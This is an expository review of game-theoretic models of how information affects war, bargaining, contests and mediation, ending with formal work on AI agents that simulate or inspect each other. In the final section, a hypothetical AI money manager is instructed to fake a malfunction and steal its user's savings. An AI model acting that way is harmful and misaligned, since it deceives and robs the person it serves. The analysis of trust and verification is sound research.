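Some facts also lose their value when the other side learns them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and revealing its plans in detail would have made it harder for Japan to win. Japan would have needed a way to prove its strength without exposing its plans. Some formal work on AI agents studies this kind of conditional disclosure.

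*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two disputes can look identical beforehand and end differently, and which of them becomes a war is effectively random.

### Wars that better information would not prevent

Rivals who agree completely about the odds may still fight if they can't rely on each other to keep a deal. Suppose that in the \$100 dispute, whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth \$55, so each side would need at least \$55 to leave the other alone, and there is only \$100. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither could trust the other to respect it. In Fearon's general version, no peace is safe from attack if

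$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B,$$

where $p_f$ is A's chance of winning if it strikes first and $p_s$ is its chance if it strikes second. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they matter more because they narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

A foreseeable shift in power can also cause a war. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 in every period, and each values the next period at 90% of the current one, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever, and a war reduces B's payoff by 1. A's chance of winning is 50% now but will be 60% from the next period on.

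- If B fights now, it can expect $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$.
- If B waits, a war will be worth only $0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3$ to it. A will then offer B just enough to match that, which is 0.3 per period.
- Even if A gives up the entire prize in the current period, waiting is therefore worth only $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$ to B.

B attacks, even though an even split in every period would give each of them 5. A would like to promise such a split, but B correctly expects A to demand more once A is stronger.

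B would not have fought if it had failed to foresee A's rise. Expecting the odds to stay even, it would have accepted 0.4 per period, which is as good for it as a war. One period later, A would be stronger and B would have to settle for 0.3, leaving B with 3.1 in total instead of 4. So a better forecast can lead to a war that would not otherwise have happened, even when the forecast is perfectly accurate. Fearon makes the related point that preventive wars happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. He adds that A might avoid the war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength.

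Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots. Mafia families apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery. The lecture *The Causes of War* adds a fourth cause, the costs of peace, such as the expense of keeping enough arms to deter an attack.

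### When a better signal starts a war

Perfect information would remove the wars that come from bluffing and guesswork, but improvements that fall short of it don't necessarily make such wars less likely.

Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a prize of 1. A fight costs A 0.2. It costs B 0.4 if B is weak, which has probability 0.4, and 0.1 if B is tough. Only B knows which it is. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A weak B expects 0.1 from a fight and a tough B expects 0.4, so A has two sensible offers:

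- An offer of 0.4 is safe. Both types accept it, and A keeps 0.6.
- An offer of 0.1 is a gamble. A weak B accepts it, and A keeps 0.9. A tough B fights, and A expects 0.3.

With no further information, the gamble is worth $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$, so A makes the safe offer and there is no war. A gambles only if it thinks B is more likely to be weak than tough.

Now give A a signal that identifies B's type correctly with probability $a$. After a "weak" signal, B is more likely to be weak than tough if $0.4a > 0.6(1-a)$, which means $a > 0.6$. From that point on, A gambles after every "weak" signal, and a war breaks out whenever the signal has mistaken a tough B for a weak one. The probability of war is

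$$0.6(1-a).$$

| Accuracy of A's signal | Chance of war | A's payoff | B's payoff | Destroyed by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Just above 60% | 24% | 0.600 | 0.328 | 0.072 |
| 80% | 12% | 0.660 | 0.304 | 0.036 |
| 90% | 6% | 0.690 | 0.292 | 0.018 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0 |

This is an example of the case raised in the first section, where better prediction sets off a fight that ignorance would have prevented. With no information, A is careful because it can't tell which opponents are weak. With partial information, A has some reason to single out opponents as weak, but it is sometimes wrong. Once A is gambling, any further improvement in the signal makes war less likely, so war is most likely when the signal is only just good enough to act on.

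The information has a positive value for A, unlike in the entry game or the reliance game. Weak opponents are worse off, because they get 0.1 instead of 0.4 when A identifies them. Before learning its own type, B would give up as much as 0.096 to stop A from using the 80% signal, and A gains only 0.06 from using it. The two could therefore make a deal in which A agrees not to use the signal, if B could check that A kept its word.

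The signal would cause just as many wars if B didn't know A had received it, because B moves last and its reply depends only on the offer. A tough B gets 0.4 whether it accepts the safe offer or fights, so it wouldn't give up even a small amount of its payoff to prove that it is tough.

The result depends on A being cautious to begin with. If B is weak with probability 0.6 instead, better information never makes war more likely. An uninformed A then gambles every time, and 40% of disputes end in war. With a signal that is just over 60% accurate, A becomes cautious after a "tough" reading, and the risk of war falls to about 16%. At 80% accuracy, the risk is 8%.

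It also matters who makes the offer. If B made it, B would offer A exactly 0.3, the value of a war to A, and there would never be a fight, whatever A knew. The trouble comes from an imperfectly informed side deciding how much to demand. (The costs of fighting are fixed here. If the parties can choose how hard to fight, information may change those as well.)

### How general is this?

Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, gives a two-type model with the same structure, in which the private information concerns strength instead of costs. The side making the demand gambles if the probability that its opponent is weak exceeds

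$$\pi^* = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{p_W - p_S + c_1 + c_2},$$

where $p_W$ and $p_S$ are its chances of beating a weak and a strong opponent. Cheap fights lower the threshold, so less evidence is enough to tempt it.

In Fey's main model, country 1 initially thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while country 2 knows the true chance. Country 1 may then receive one piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish, which is good with a probability equal to that true chance. It then makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the two countries' costs of fighting add up to $C$, the risk of war is $1 - C$ without news and $1 - 4C^2$ after bad news (for $C$ below 1/2). Bad news therefore raises the risk whenever $C$ is below 1/4. Country 1 demands less after bad news, but country 2 is also more likely to be strong enough to refuse.

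This result is limited because it covers only the risk after a particular piece of news. At $C = 0.2$, the risk is 80% without news, 84% after bad news and 67% after good news. Good and bad news are equally likely, so news lowers the average risk to about 76%. The same formulas show that one piece of news lowers the average risk unless fighting would cost the two sides more than about nine tenths of the prize. But in the two-type example above, the average risk rises from zero to 24%.

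Fey also shows that, for any fixed number of signals, most sets of signals raise the risk if the costs of fighting are low enough. As the number of signals grows without limit, the risk goes to zero. Letting country 1 make an offer before the news arrives as well as after it doesn't help, because every type of opponent rejects the first offer and the outcome is the same as with a single offer. News can also leave a country less certain. In one of Fey's examples, a country that is 75% sure its opponent is weak becomes only 60% sure after a bad signal.

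Fey contrasts his findings with those of Reed, who found that less uncertainty makes war less likely. Reed reduced the spread of a country's beliefs while holding their average fixed. A real signal usually moves the average too, which changes what the country demands.

*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) includes a study, co-written with Thomas Jensen, in which the opponent has one of three levels of willingness to fight. Complete information again guarantees peace, but a better signal sometimes makes war more likely. With more possible levels, there are more points at which a slightly better signal can lead a country to make a lower offer.

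In a model by Arena and Wolford, which Fey summarises, a country chooses how much to spend on arms and intelligence. It may rationally buy intelligence that could produce a signal leading to a higher risk of war than if it had bought none. As in the two-type example, the country accepts some risk of war to improve its own payoff.

Bils and Spaniel's *Policy Bargaining and Militarized Conflict* (2017) studies a proposer that is uncertain about which policy its rival wants, rather than about how strong the rival is or how much it minds fighting. In that setting, peace can become more likely as the proposer becomes less certain. Talk can also help, because a rival whose wishes are compatible with the proposer's has no reason to hide them.

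The historical evidence is mixed, as we would expect from these models. Fey reports that Ramsay found little evidence that information from battles ends wars, while Kaplow and Gartzke found preliminary evidence that less military uncertainty means less conflict. Schultz studied 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980 and found that democracies, whose intentions are easier to read, bluffed less and met less resistance when they made threats. If information raises the risk of conflict in some disputes and lowers it in others, its average effect across all disputes may reveal little about its effect in either group.

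### Spying on a decision

In the examples so far, the hidden fact is a trait that B can't change. If the hidden fact is a decision, B can change it in response to spying, as in Solan and Yariv's model. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state that can secretly build a bomb and a rival that can destroy it. The rival's intelligence service reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a probability that both sides know. The state can also prove that it has no bomb by opening its facilities, but some states find this so humiliating that they would rather be attacked.

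In one of their examples, the payoffs are these.

| | State's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

Jelnov and colleagues work through the case of 80% precision. Their formulas give the following for a state that refuses inspection.

| Precision of the intelligence | State builds | Rival attacks | Rival attacks after correctly hearing "no bomb" | State's expected payoff |
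|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 87% | 73% | 0.108 |
| 80% | 82% | 81% | 37.5% | 0.125 |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 0 | 0.145 |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 0 | 0.150 |

Attacks become steadily less likely as intelligence becomes more precise, with a sudden drop when precision passes about 86%. Below that point, the state has a fair chance of hiding a bomb and usually builds one. The rival attacks after every "bomb" report and after some "no bomb" reports. Building becomes more common as precision rises from 60% to 80%, because the rival trusts a "no bomb" report more, which makes an undetected bomb safer. Above 86%, the state rarely builds, so many "bomb" reports are false alarms. The rival doesn't always attack after a "bomb" report, because the chance that there is a bomb is still only 53%.

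In this model, better intelligence benefits both sides, including the one being watched. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the watched state might benefit from leaking information to its rival's spies. They apply the model to Iraq in 2003, where Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate fully with inspectors although he had no such weapons. The case illustrates how a mistaken attack could happen, but it does not test the model.

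The happy result depends on the state knowing how good the rival's intelligence is before it decides whether to build. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) drops this assumption and lets only the rival know how precise its intelligence is. The outcome then depends on the state's belief about the precision as well as the precision itself. If the state overestimates the rival's poor intelligence service, it will seldom build, and the rival will not attack because it knows that its reports are unreliable and that a bomb is unlikely. The state can be better off for this mistake, because if it correctly guessed that the service was poor, it would build more often and the rival would attack.

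Biran and colleagues also let the state, when it builds a bomb, jam the rival's signals. Better jamming equipment lowers the state's payoff, because the rival responds by attacking more readily. The state would do best to commit to not using the equipment, if it could do so credibly.

Changing what the rival wants can reverse the result. In a model by Baliga and Sjöström that Jelnov and colleagues describe, one type of rival attacks only states that lack the bomb, because a bomb would deter it. A state can then protect itself by leaving everyone unsure whether it has a bomb, and greater ambiguity makes the state less likely to build one. More accurate intelligence would be likely to prevent a war if the rival would attack to destroy a bomb, but could remove a useful bluff if a bomb would deter the rival.

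### Mediators who keep secrets

If bluffing stops rivals from sharing what they know, a trusted mediator might help. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find that the mediator should sometimes hide one side's weakness from a strong opponent.

A simplified example shows why. Two rivals dispute a prize of 100. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A fight destroys 30 of the prize. If a strong rival fights a weak one, the strong one takes the remaining 70. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 35. Each privately tells the mediator whether it is strong, and the mediator recommends a division but cannot enforce it.

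Suppose the mediator passes on everything it hears. A strong rival that knows its opponent is weak will insist on 70, so the mediator recommends a 70-30 split for unequal pairs and an even split for two weak rivals. A weak rival is then tempted to claim to be strong, because that would get it 70 instead of 50 against another weak rival. The risk of a fight has to deter this lie, so talks between two rivals who both claim to be strong must break down at least 80% of the time. Both rivals are strong in a quarter of all pairs, so at least 20% of disputes end in a fight.

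Now suppose the mediator keeps the reports to itself:

1. It recommends an even split to half of the strong pairs and lets talks break down for the other half.
2. It also recommends an even split to 37.5% of the unequal pairs, without giving a reason. For the rest, it recommends 70 and 30.
3. A strong rival who hears "even split" can't tell which kind of pair it is in. The chance that its opponent is strong is 4/7, so a fight is worth $4/7 \times 35 + 3/7 \times 70 = 50$, and it has no reason to refuse.

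A weak rival can expect 43.75 whether it lies or tells the truth. Keeping a weak rival honest now takes fewer breakdowns, because a rival who claims to be strong is less likely to get 70. Only 12.5% of disputes end in a fight.

An arbitrator who could enforce any division would do no better than a mediator in this example, as long as the rivals were free to fight instead of taking part. Hörner and colleagues proved in a 2010 version of their paper that this holds throughout their model. They also found that mediation beats direct talks when conflict is intense or when the parties know little about each other. This advantage depends on confidentiality because, as they point out, rivals who talk directly can't tell a third party something in confidence.

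The remaining 12.5% illustrates a general finding by Fey and Ramsay, which Fey cites, that private information can make some risk of war unavoidable. But withholding information works here only because the mediator has to get it from the rivals themselves. If the rivals could observe each other's strength directly and reliably, the mediator wouldn't have to persuade them to tell the truth. Strong rivals would get 70 from weak ones, equals would split the prize, and they would never fight. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when knowledge depends on what people choose to reveal.

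### What bargainers do

Laboratory experiments can vary what each bargainer knows without changing what they are bargaining over. Roth and Murnighan reported such an experiment in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982). Pairs of participants bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which was \$20 for one participant and \$5 for the other. If they failed to agree in time, neither got anything.

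Each participant knew their own prize. Roth and Murnighan varied whether neither, one or both also knew the other's prize, and whether it was common knowledge who knew what. Agreements stayed close to an even division of the tickets unless the participant with the \$5 prize knew both prizes. In that case, they shifted towards giving that participant more tickets, to make up for the smaller prize.

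Disagreements were more frequent when it was not common knowledge who knew what. A bargainer who claims to have a small prize and demands extra tickets may be honest or bluffing, and the other bargainer may not know the prizes or may be pretending not to. Most of the models in this section leave out this doubt by assuming that each side knows how well informed the other is.

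## Better information and how hard the parties fight

The bargaining models in the last section fixed the cost of a fight in advance, so information could only change whether one started. But rivals usually also choose how much effort to put into a fight. Economists model this choice as a *contest*, in which each side spends effort to improve its chance of winning a prize and can't recover that effort, win or lose. Wars, lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and patent races all have this structure to some degree.

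The players' combined payoff in a contest is the value of the prize to whoever wins it, minus the cost of everyone's effort. Information can reduce effort without making the players better off if the side that values the prize less also wins more often. Effort in a patent race may benefit outsiders, but in a war it is mostly waste, so total effort is a better measure of wasteful conflict than the players' combined payoff.

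### Learning how much the rival wants the prize

In an *all-pay auction*, the side that spends more wins for certain. Suppose two players each value the prize at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely and the two values independent.

If each player knows only its own value $v$, it spends effort $v^2/2$ in equilibrium. A player that instead spent as if its value were $z$ would win with probability $z$ and expect a payoff of $zv - z^2/2$, which is highest at $z = v$. The average effort is 1/6 per player, or 1/3 in total.

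Now suppose both values are common knowledge. Call the lower one $L$ and the higher one $H$. Neither player can afford to be predictable, because its rival would either spend slightly more or give up, so both randomise. The player with the higher value spends an amount drawn evenly from 0 to $L$. The other spends nothing with probability $1 - L/H$ and otherwise does the same. Their average total effort is

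$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[L] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{L^2}{H}\right] = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{9} = \frac{5}{18} \approx 0.28.$$

The players spend 1/18 less when values are known, but their combined payoff is still 1/3. The player who values the prize more always wins when values are private but loses a quarter of the time when they are known, which lowers the average value of the prize to its winner by exactly 1/18. *Private versus complete information in auctions* (Morath and Münster, 2008) showed that payoffs are the same under private and complete information in several standard auctions, and that total spending in the all-pay auction is lower under complete information.

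The averages conceal large differences between pairs of rivals.

| The two values | Total effort, values private | Total effort, values known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Unequal rivals fight much less when they know how unequal they are. Evenly matched rivals fight harder, and when both value the prize at 0.8, they spend 0.8 in total.

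### Would rivals agree to share?

*Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) models a contest in which each player decides in advance whether to give its rival hard evidence of how much it values winning. The paper's formulas give the following results for values between 0 and 1.

| Who reveals its value | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
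| Only A | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.293 |
| Both | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.278 |

Each disclosure lowers total effort, but neither player would disclose on its own. Whatever B does, A loses about 0.06 by revealing its value. Kovenock and colleagues prove that revealing hurts the player who does it whenever both players' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Even if the players decide after learning their own values, one that expects its rival to stay silent prefers to stay silent too, whatever its value.

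In this example, the players are indifferent to an agreement under which each reveals its value only if the other does. They would strictly prefer the agreement if they had a standard form of risk aversion. It can also appeal to both if one is likely to value the prize more than the other. For example, if A's value lies between 0 and 1 and B's between 0 and $h$, B wants the agreement when $h$ is above 1, and A accepts it when $h$ is above 2.

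### Learning what the prize is worth

These results reverse when the hidden fact concerns the prize itself. Suppose two firms compete for a licence whose value to both is the sum of two amounts between 0 and 1, and each firm knows a different one of the amounts. If neither reveals its amount, they spend 2/3 in total, and each expects a profit of 1/6. If both reveal, they spend 1, the full average value of the licence, and make no profit. If only one reveals, it makes no profit, its rival still makes 1/6, and they spend 5/6. Neither firm would agree to share in this setting.

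Each firm's profit came entirely from knowing something the other did not. Once both know what the licence is worth, neither has an advantage, and they compete until no profit is left.

Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, examines the case where only one side knows the prize's value. He uses a *lottery contest*, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so the player who exerts more effort is more likely to win but can still lose. The table applies his formulas to a prize whose value, the same for both sides, is equally likely to be 1 or 4.

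| Who knows the value | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Only A | 0.813 | 0.563 | 1.125 |
| Both | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

When only A knows the prize's value, B wins 56% of the time. A makes little effort when the prize is poor, so B wins 75% of the time then, but only 37.5% when it is valuable. B allows for this by making less effort than it would if neither side knew the value. In more extreme cases, where the prize is usually worth little but occasionally a great deal, the uninformed side's chance of winning can approach 100%, though it still does worse overall than the informed side.

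The information has positive value for A, even though B knows that A has it. If B can get it too, B gains by doing so, and both players' payoffs return to 0.625. Each side therefore has a reason to buy information that benefits neither once both have it, and B's purchase raises total effort back to its original level.

Lottery contests also respond differently from all-pay auctions when rivals learn each other's private values. If each side's value is independently 1 or 4 with equal chances, total effort averages 1.025 whether or not the rivals know each other's values. With that knowledge, evenly matched rivals again exert more effort and unequal ones exert less, but here the two effects cancel exactly.

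### Seeing the rival's effort

A player may also be able to foresee its rival's effort. Wärneryd solves lottery contests in which one side commits its effort and the other sees it before responding. The results below are for a weaker side that values the prize at 2 and a stronger side that values it at 3.

| Who sees the other's effort | Weaker side's payoff | Stronger side's payoff | Total effort |
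|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Stronger side | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Weaker side | 0.13 | 1.13 | 1.50 |

When the stronger side can see the weaker side's effort before choosing its own, the weaker side holds back, because extra effort would provoke a stronger response. Both then do better than if neither could see the other's effort. If the weaker side is the one watching, the stronger side fights hard to discourage it. Foresight therefore has a negative value for the weaker side, as it does for the driver in Chicken, but here it also increases the total effort. Baik and Shogren found that if the sides can choose when to commit, the weaker one goes first and the stronger one waits, which takes less total effort than the reverse order or moving at the same time.

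People in laboratory contests do not follow these calculations closely. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista ran lottery contests in which one player invested first and the other saw the amount before responding. They varied whether players knew each other's valuations of the prize, which could differ and ranged from 100 to 900. If all valuations in that range are equally likely, the theory predicts that first movers will invest about 138 on average when both valuations are known and 128 when they are private. In the experiment, first movers invested about half their own valuation, which would be 250 for someone in the middle of the range. Second movers mostly either dropped out or matched the first investment, sometimes slightly exceeding it. The predicted effect of information on first movers, a difference of about 10, is much smaller than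 the amount they overspent.

Brookins and Ryvkin (2013), in *An experimental study of bidding in contests of incomplete information*, varied what players knew about each other's costs, in groups of two and four, and also found only partial agreement with theory. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports that contestants spent more than the equilibrium level on average. When the prize had a common value, they often spent more than they could expect it to be worth if they won. Theory better predicted who benefits when only one bidder is informed. In dissertation experiments, Rentschler found that the informed bidder earned more because of its information in both all-pay auctions and lottery contests.

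### When effort gets harder to supply

So far each extra unit of effort has cost the same as the last. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, allow it to cost more as effort rises. They study lottery contests between identical players who all receive the same information. The cost of effort $x$ is $w\,d(x)$, where $w$ may be uncertain, and the results depend on

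$$R_d(x) = \frac{x\,d''(x)}{d'(x)},$$

which is roughly the percentage by which the cost of the next unit rises when effort rises by 1%. If $R_d$ increases with effort, public information never lowers the players' payoffs. If it decreases, public information never raises them. If it is constant, as when cost is proportional to effort or to its square, public information makes no difference to payoffs.

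These players always have equal chances of winning, so information can change their payoffs only by changing their cost of effort. When $R_d$ increases, players who know the prize is valuable raise their spending less than in proportion to its value, and the average cost falls.

In one of their examples, two players have $d(x) = x^2/2 + 2x$, for which $R_d$ increases. Either $w$ is 1/4 and the prize is worth 1 or 3, or the prize is worth 2 and $w$ is 1/8 or 3/8.

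| What is uncertain | Effort per player, unknown → known | Payoff per player, unknown → known |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 0.732 → 0.707 | 0.567 → 0.573 |
| Cost of effort | 0.732 → 0.882 | 0.567 → 0.574 |

When the players learn the cost of effort, they make 20% more effort and are still better off, because they make most of it when the cost is low. A measure of conflict based on effort would therefore rise even though the players gain. Two armies that learn when ammunition is cheap, for example, may fire more shells and spend less on them, but the damage the shells do would have to count as a further loss.

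### Trading strength for information

Information can also substitute for strength. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies two commanders who each divide a fixed amount of force among several battlefields. The commander with more force at a battlefield wins that battlefield's value from the other. In the *General Lotto* version, a commander has to stay within that amount only on average, which makes the game easier to solve.

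Suppose one of three battlefields is worth ten times as much as each of the others, and their values add up to 1. The weaker side has half as much force as the stronger. If neither side knows which battlefield is most valuable, the weaker side expects a payoff of −0.5. If only the weaker side knows, and the stronger side is aware of this, the weaker side's expected payoff rises to 0.125, so it comes out ahead.

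The weaker side could give up as much as 60% of its force for the information without ending up worse off. If the two minor battlefields are each worth 90% as much as the main one, it could give up only about 6%. The limit depends on how much it can gain by concentrating its force in the right place.

These zero-sum games fix the size of the stronger side's forces, so it can't raise a larger army, the most obvious response to a better-informed opponent. The games therefore show how much force a side would trade for information, but not that the trade would make the war use fewer resources overall.

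### When information reduces effort

Whether information reduces effort often depends on whether it discourages one of the sides. Suppose the sides in a lottery contest value the prize at $v - \delta$ and $v + \delta$, and both know this. By Wärneryd's formula, their total effort is

$$\frac{v^2 - \delta^2}{2v}.$$

Two parties who each value a prize at 2.5 spend 1.25 in total, compared with 0.8 when one values it at 1 and the other at 4. The party that values the prize less has less reason to try, so the other does not need to try as hard.

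Information about the rivals therefore reduces effort when it reveals a large gap between them, and tends to increase effort when it reveals that they are close. The effect across many disputes depends on how the contest picks a winner. In the all-pay auction, under the conditions that Kovenock and colleagues assume, the reduction in effort from unequal pairs outweighs the increase from equal ones, but it does not in the lottery contest with two equally likely values.

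Information about the prize reveals no such gap, because both sides value the prize equally. It can still reduce effort while only one side has it, since the other side has reason to be cautious. But in the lottery contest that reduction disappears when the other side also learns the value, and in the licence example total effort is highest when both firms know everything. If one side can foresee the other's effort, total effort falls when the stronger side has the foresight and rises when the weaker side does.

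## Formal models of AI agents that can predict or inspect each other

In the models discussed so far, players learn about each other through spies, noisy signals and announcements. Software allows more direct methods. Someone with a copy of a program can run it in a test environment to see what it does before dealing with the original. Someone who can read the code may be able to work out how the program would respond to another program, or to moves nobody has made yet. People and firms can't offer a rival anything comparable, even when they want to be trusted.

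### Running a copy first

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, take an ordinary two-player game and give player 1 one extra action, which is to pay a cost $c$ to simulate player 2. The simulation shows exactly what player 2 will do, and player 1 then chooses its best response. If player 2's action is $b$, player 1's payoff is

$$u_1(\text{simulate}, b) = \max_{a} u_1(a,b) - c,$$

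and player 2 gets whatever that response gives it. Player 2 can't tell whether player 1 has simulated it, or at least can't act on knowing.

In the main example, Alice has \$100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of \$50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take both the savings and the profit, \$150,000 in total. Bobble shares some of the code, and for \$7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

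| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the AI, she walks out, because Bobble would rob her, and both get nothing. If she can, she still won't do so every time. Bobble would then always cooperate, and Alice could save the \$7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to defect again. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides randomise:

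- The AI defects 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of $0.07 \times 100 = 7$, the same as simulating.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. A defecting AI then earns Bobble $150/6 = 25$ on average, the same as a cooperating one.

Alice gains \$16,250 on average and Bobble gains \$25,000. The same reasoning gives the equilibrium for other costs.

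| Cost of simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | \$23,750 | \$25,000 |
| \$7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | \$16,250 | \$25,000 |
| \$15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | \$6,250 | \$25,000 |
| Above \$20,000 | Usually | Never | 0 | 0 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often when the cost of simulation falls. She simulates at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her simulation cost. The cost instead affects how often Bobble defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, apart from jumps at a finite number of cost values.

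Simulation makes both parties better off here, but it also leads to theft. In about 1.2% of cases (7% of 1/6), Alice trusts blindly and loses her savings, which never happened when she walked out. Counting betrayals would therefore be a misleading way to judge whether simulation helped.

In the example's equilibrium, knowing the AI's move is worth exactly the \$7,000 that Alice pays for it, so she gains nothing on balance from each simulation. Having the option to simulate is still worth \$16,250 to her, because it changes what Bobble does. This is Neyman's distinction between learning something in a given game and changing which game one is in.

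Kovařík and colleagues generalise the example to *generalised trust games*, in which both players would do strictly better than in any existing equilibrium if player 2 could visibly commit to an action first. If simulation is cheap enough, it creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every old one. (The theorem excludes games in which player 1 has equally good responses that player 2 doesn't value equally.) The old equilibrium can remain alongside the new one. In the example, if simulation costs \$7,000 and the AI defects at least 72% of the time, Alice does best to walk out without simulating, so Bobble has no reason to change the AI.

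### When simulation makes someone worse off

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In Kovařík and colleagues' commitment game, player 1 is the simulator and its payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 goes left, because left is better for it whatever player 1 does. Player 1 goes down and gets 2. If player 1 is sure to simulate, it becomes a follower, like the driver with foresight in Chicken. Player 2 can then go right and rely on player 1 to see this and go up. Player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and player 2's rises from 1 to 2.

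If simulation has a small cost $c$, player 1 simulates only if it is uncertain about player 2's move. There is then an equilibrium in which player 2 goes left with probability $c/2$, and player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise goes up. Player 1 gets $1 - c/2$ and player 2 gets 2. The original equilibrium also survives, because player 1 has no reason to simulate a player who is certain to go left. It disappears only if someone subsidises simulation, so that player 1 always simulates. If the subsidy is less than 1, player 1 is then worse off than if it could not simulate at all.

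No payoff is lost overall in the commitment game, where the two payoffs add up to 3 before and after, so Chicken is a better test of whether simulation leads to conflict. We can use the earlier payoffs (3 each if both swerve, 4 and 2 if only one keeps going, 1 each if they crash) and let driver 1 give up $c$ of its payoff to foresee driver 2's move. The equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time survives only if $c$ is at least 0.5, which is what the foresight is worth to driver 1 in that equilibrium. If $c$ is lower, there are two equilibria in which one driver always gives way, and a third in which both randomise. In the third, driver 1 keeps going with probability 2/3 and simulates otherwise, while driver 2 keeps going with probability $c$.

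| Equilibrium in which drivers randomise | Crashes | Driver 1 gets | Driver 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 25% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Simulation costs 0.45 | 30% | 2.65 | 2.00 |
| Simulation costs 0.3 | 20% | 3.10 | 2.00 |
| Simulation costs 0.1 | 7% | 3.70 | 2.00 |

Driver 2 sometimes keeps going, hoping that driver 1 will simulate this choice and swerve. If driver 1 isn't simulating, they crash. As with the signal about a bargainer's toughness, the danger is greatest when prediction is only just worth using, and it shrinks as prediction gets easier. It also depends on which equilibrium the drivers reach, since nobody crashes in the other two. Kovařík and colleagues point out that subsidising simulation would leave only the equilibrium in which the simulator gives way.

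Simulation can also leave both players worse off when they can cooperate only if one of them can keep a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, player 1 proposes a joint business. If player 2 accepts, each gets 100, and player 2 puts its profit in an account with a random four-letter password. Player 1 can then try to steal the money, and gets 200 if it guesses the password and −999 if it doesn't. With 456,976 possible passwords, player 1 won't try. But a perfect simulation of player 2 would reveal the password. If simulating is cheap, player 1 would do it and steal the money, so player 2 turns the business down and neither gets the 100. This is close to the entry game in the first section, in which player 2 stays away because of what player 1 knows.

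The most useful price can lie between zero and a prohibitive level. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob, and Bob then picks one of two activities. One is a guessing game in which Alice almost certainly loses 150 to Bob. The other is the joint business with the password.

- If Alice can't simulate Bob, he picks the guessing game, so she walks out.
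- If she can simulate him for free, she would win the guessing game but also steal his password, so he walks out.
- If simulation costs 101, it costs slightly more than the 100 she would gain by stealing. The risk of being cheated can still justify simulating, but the chance to steal can't.

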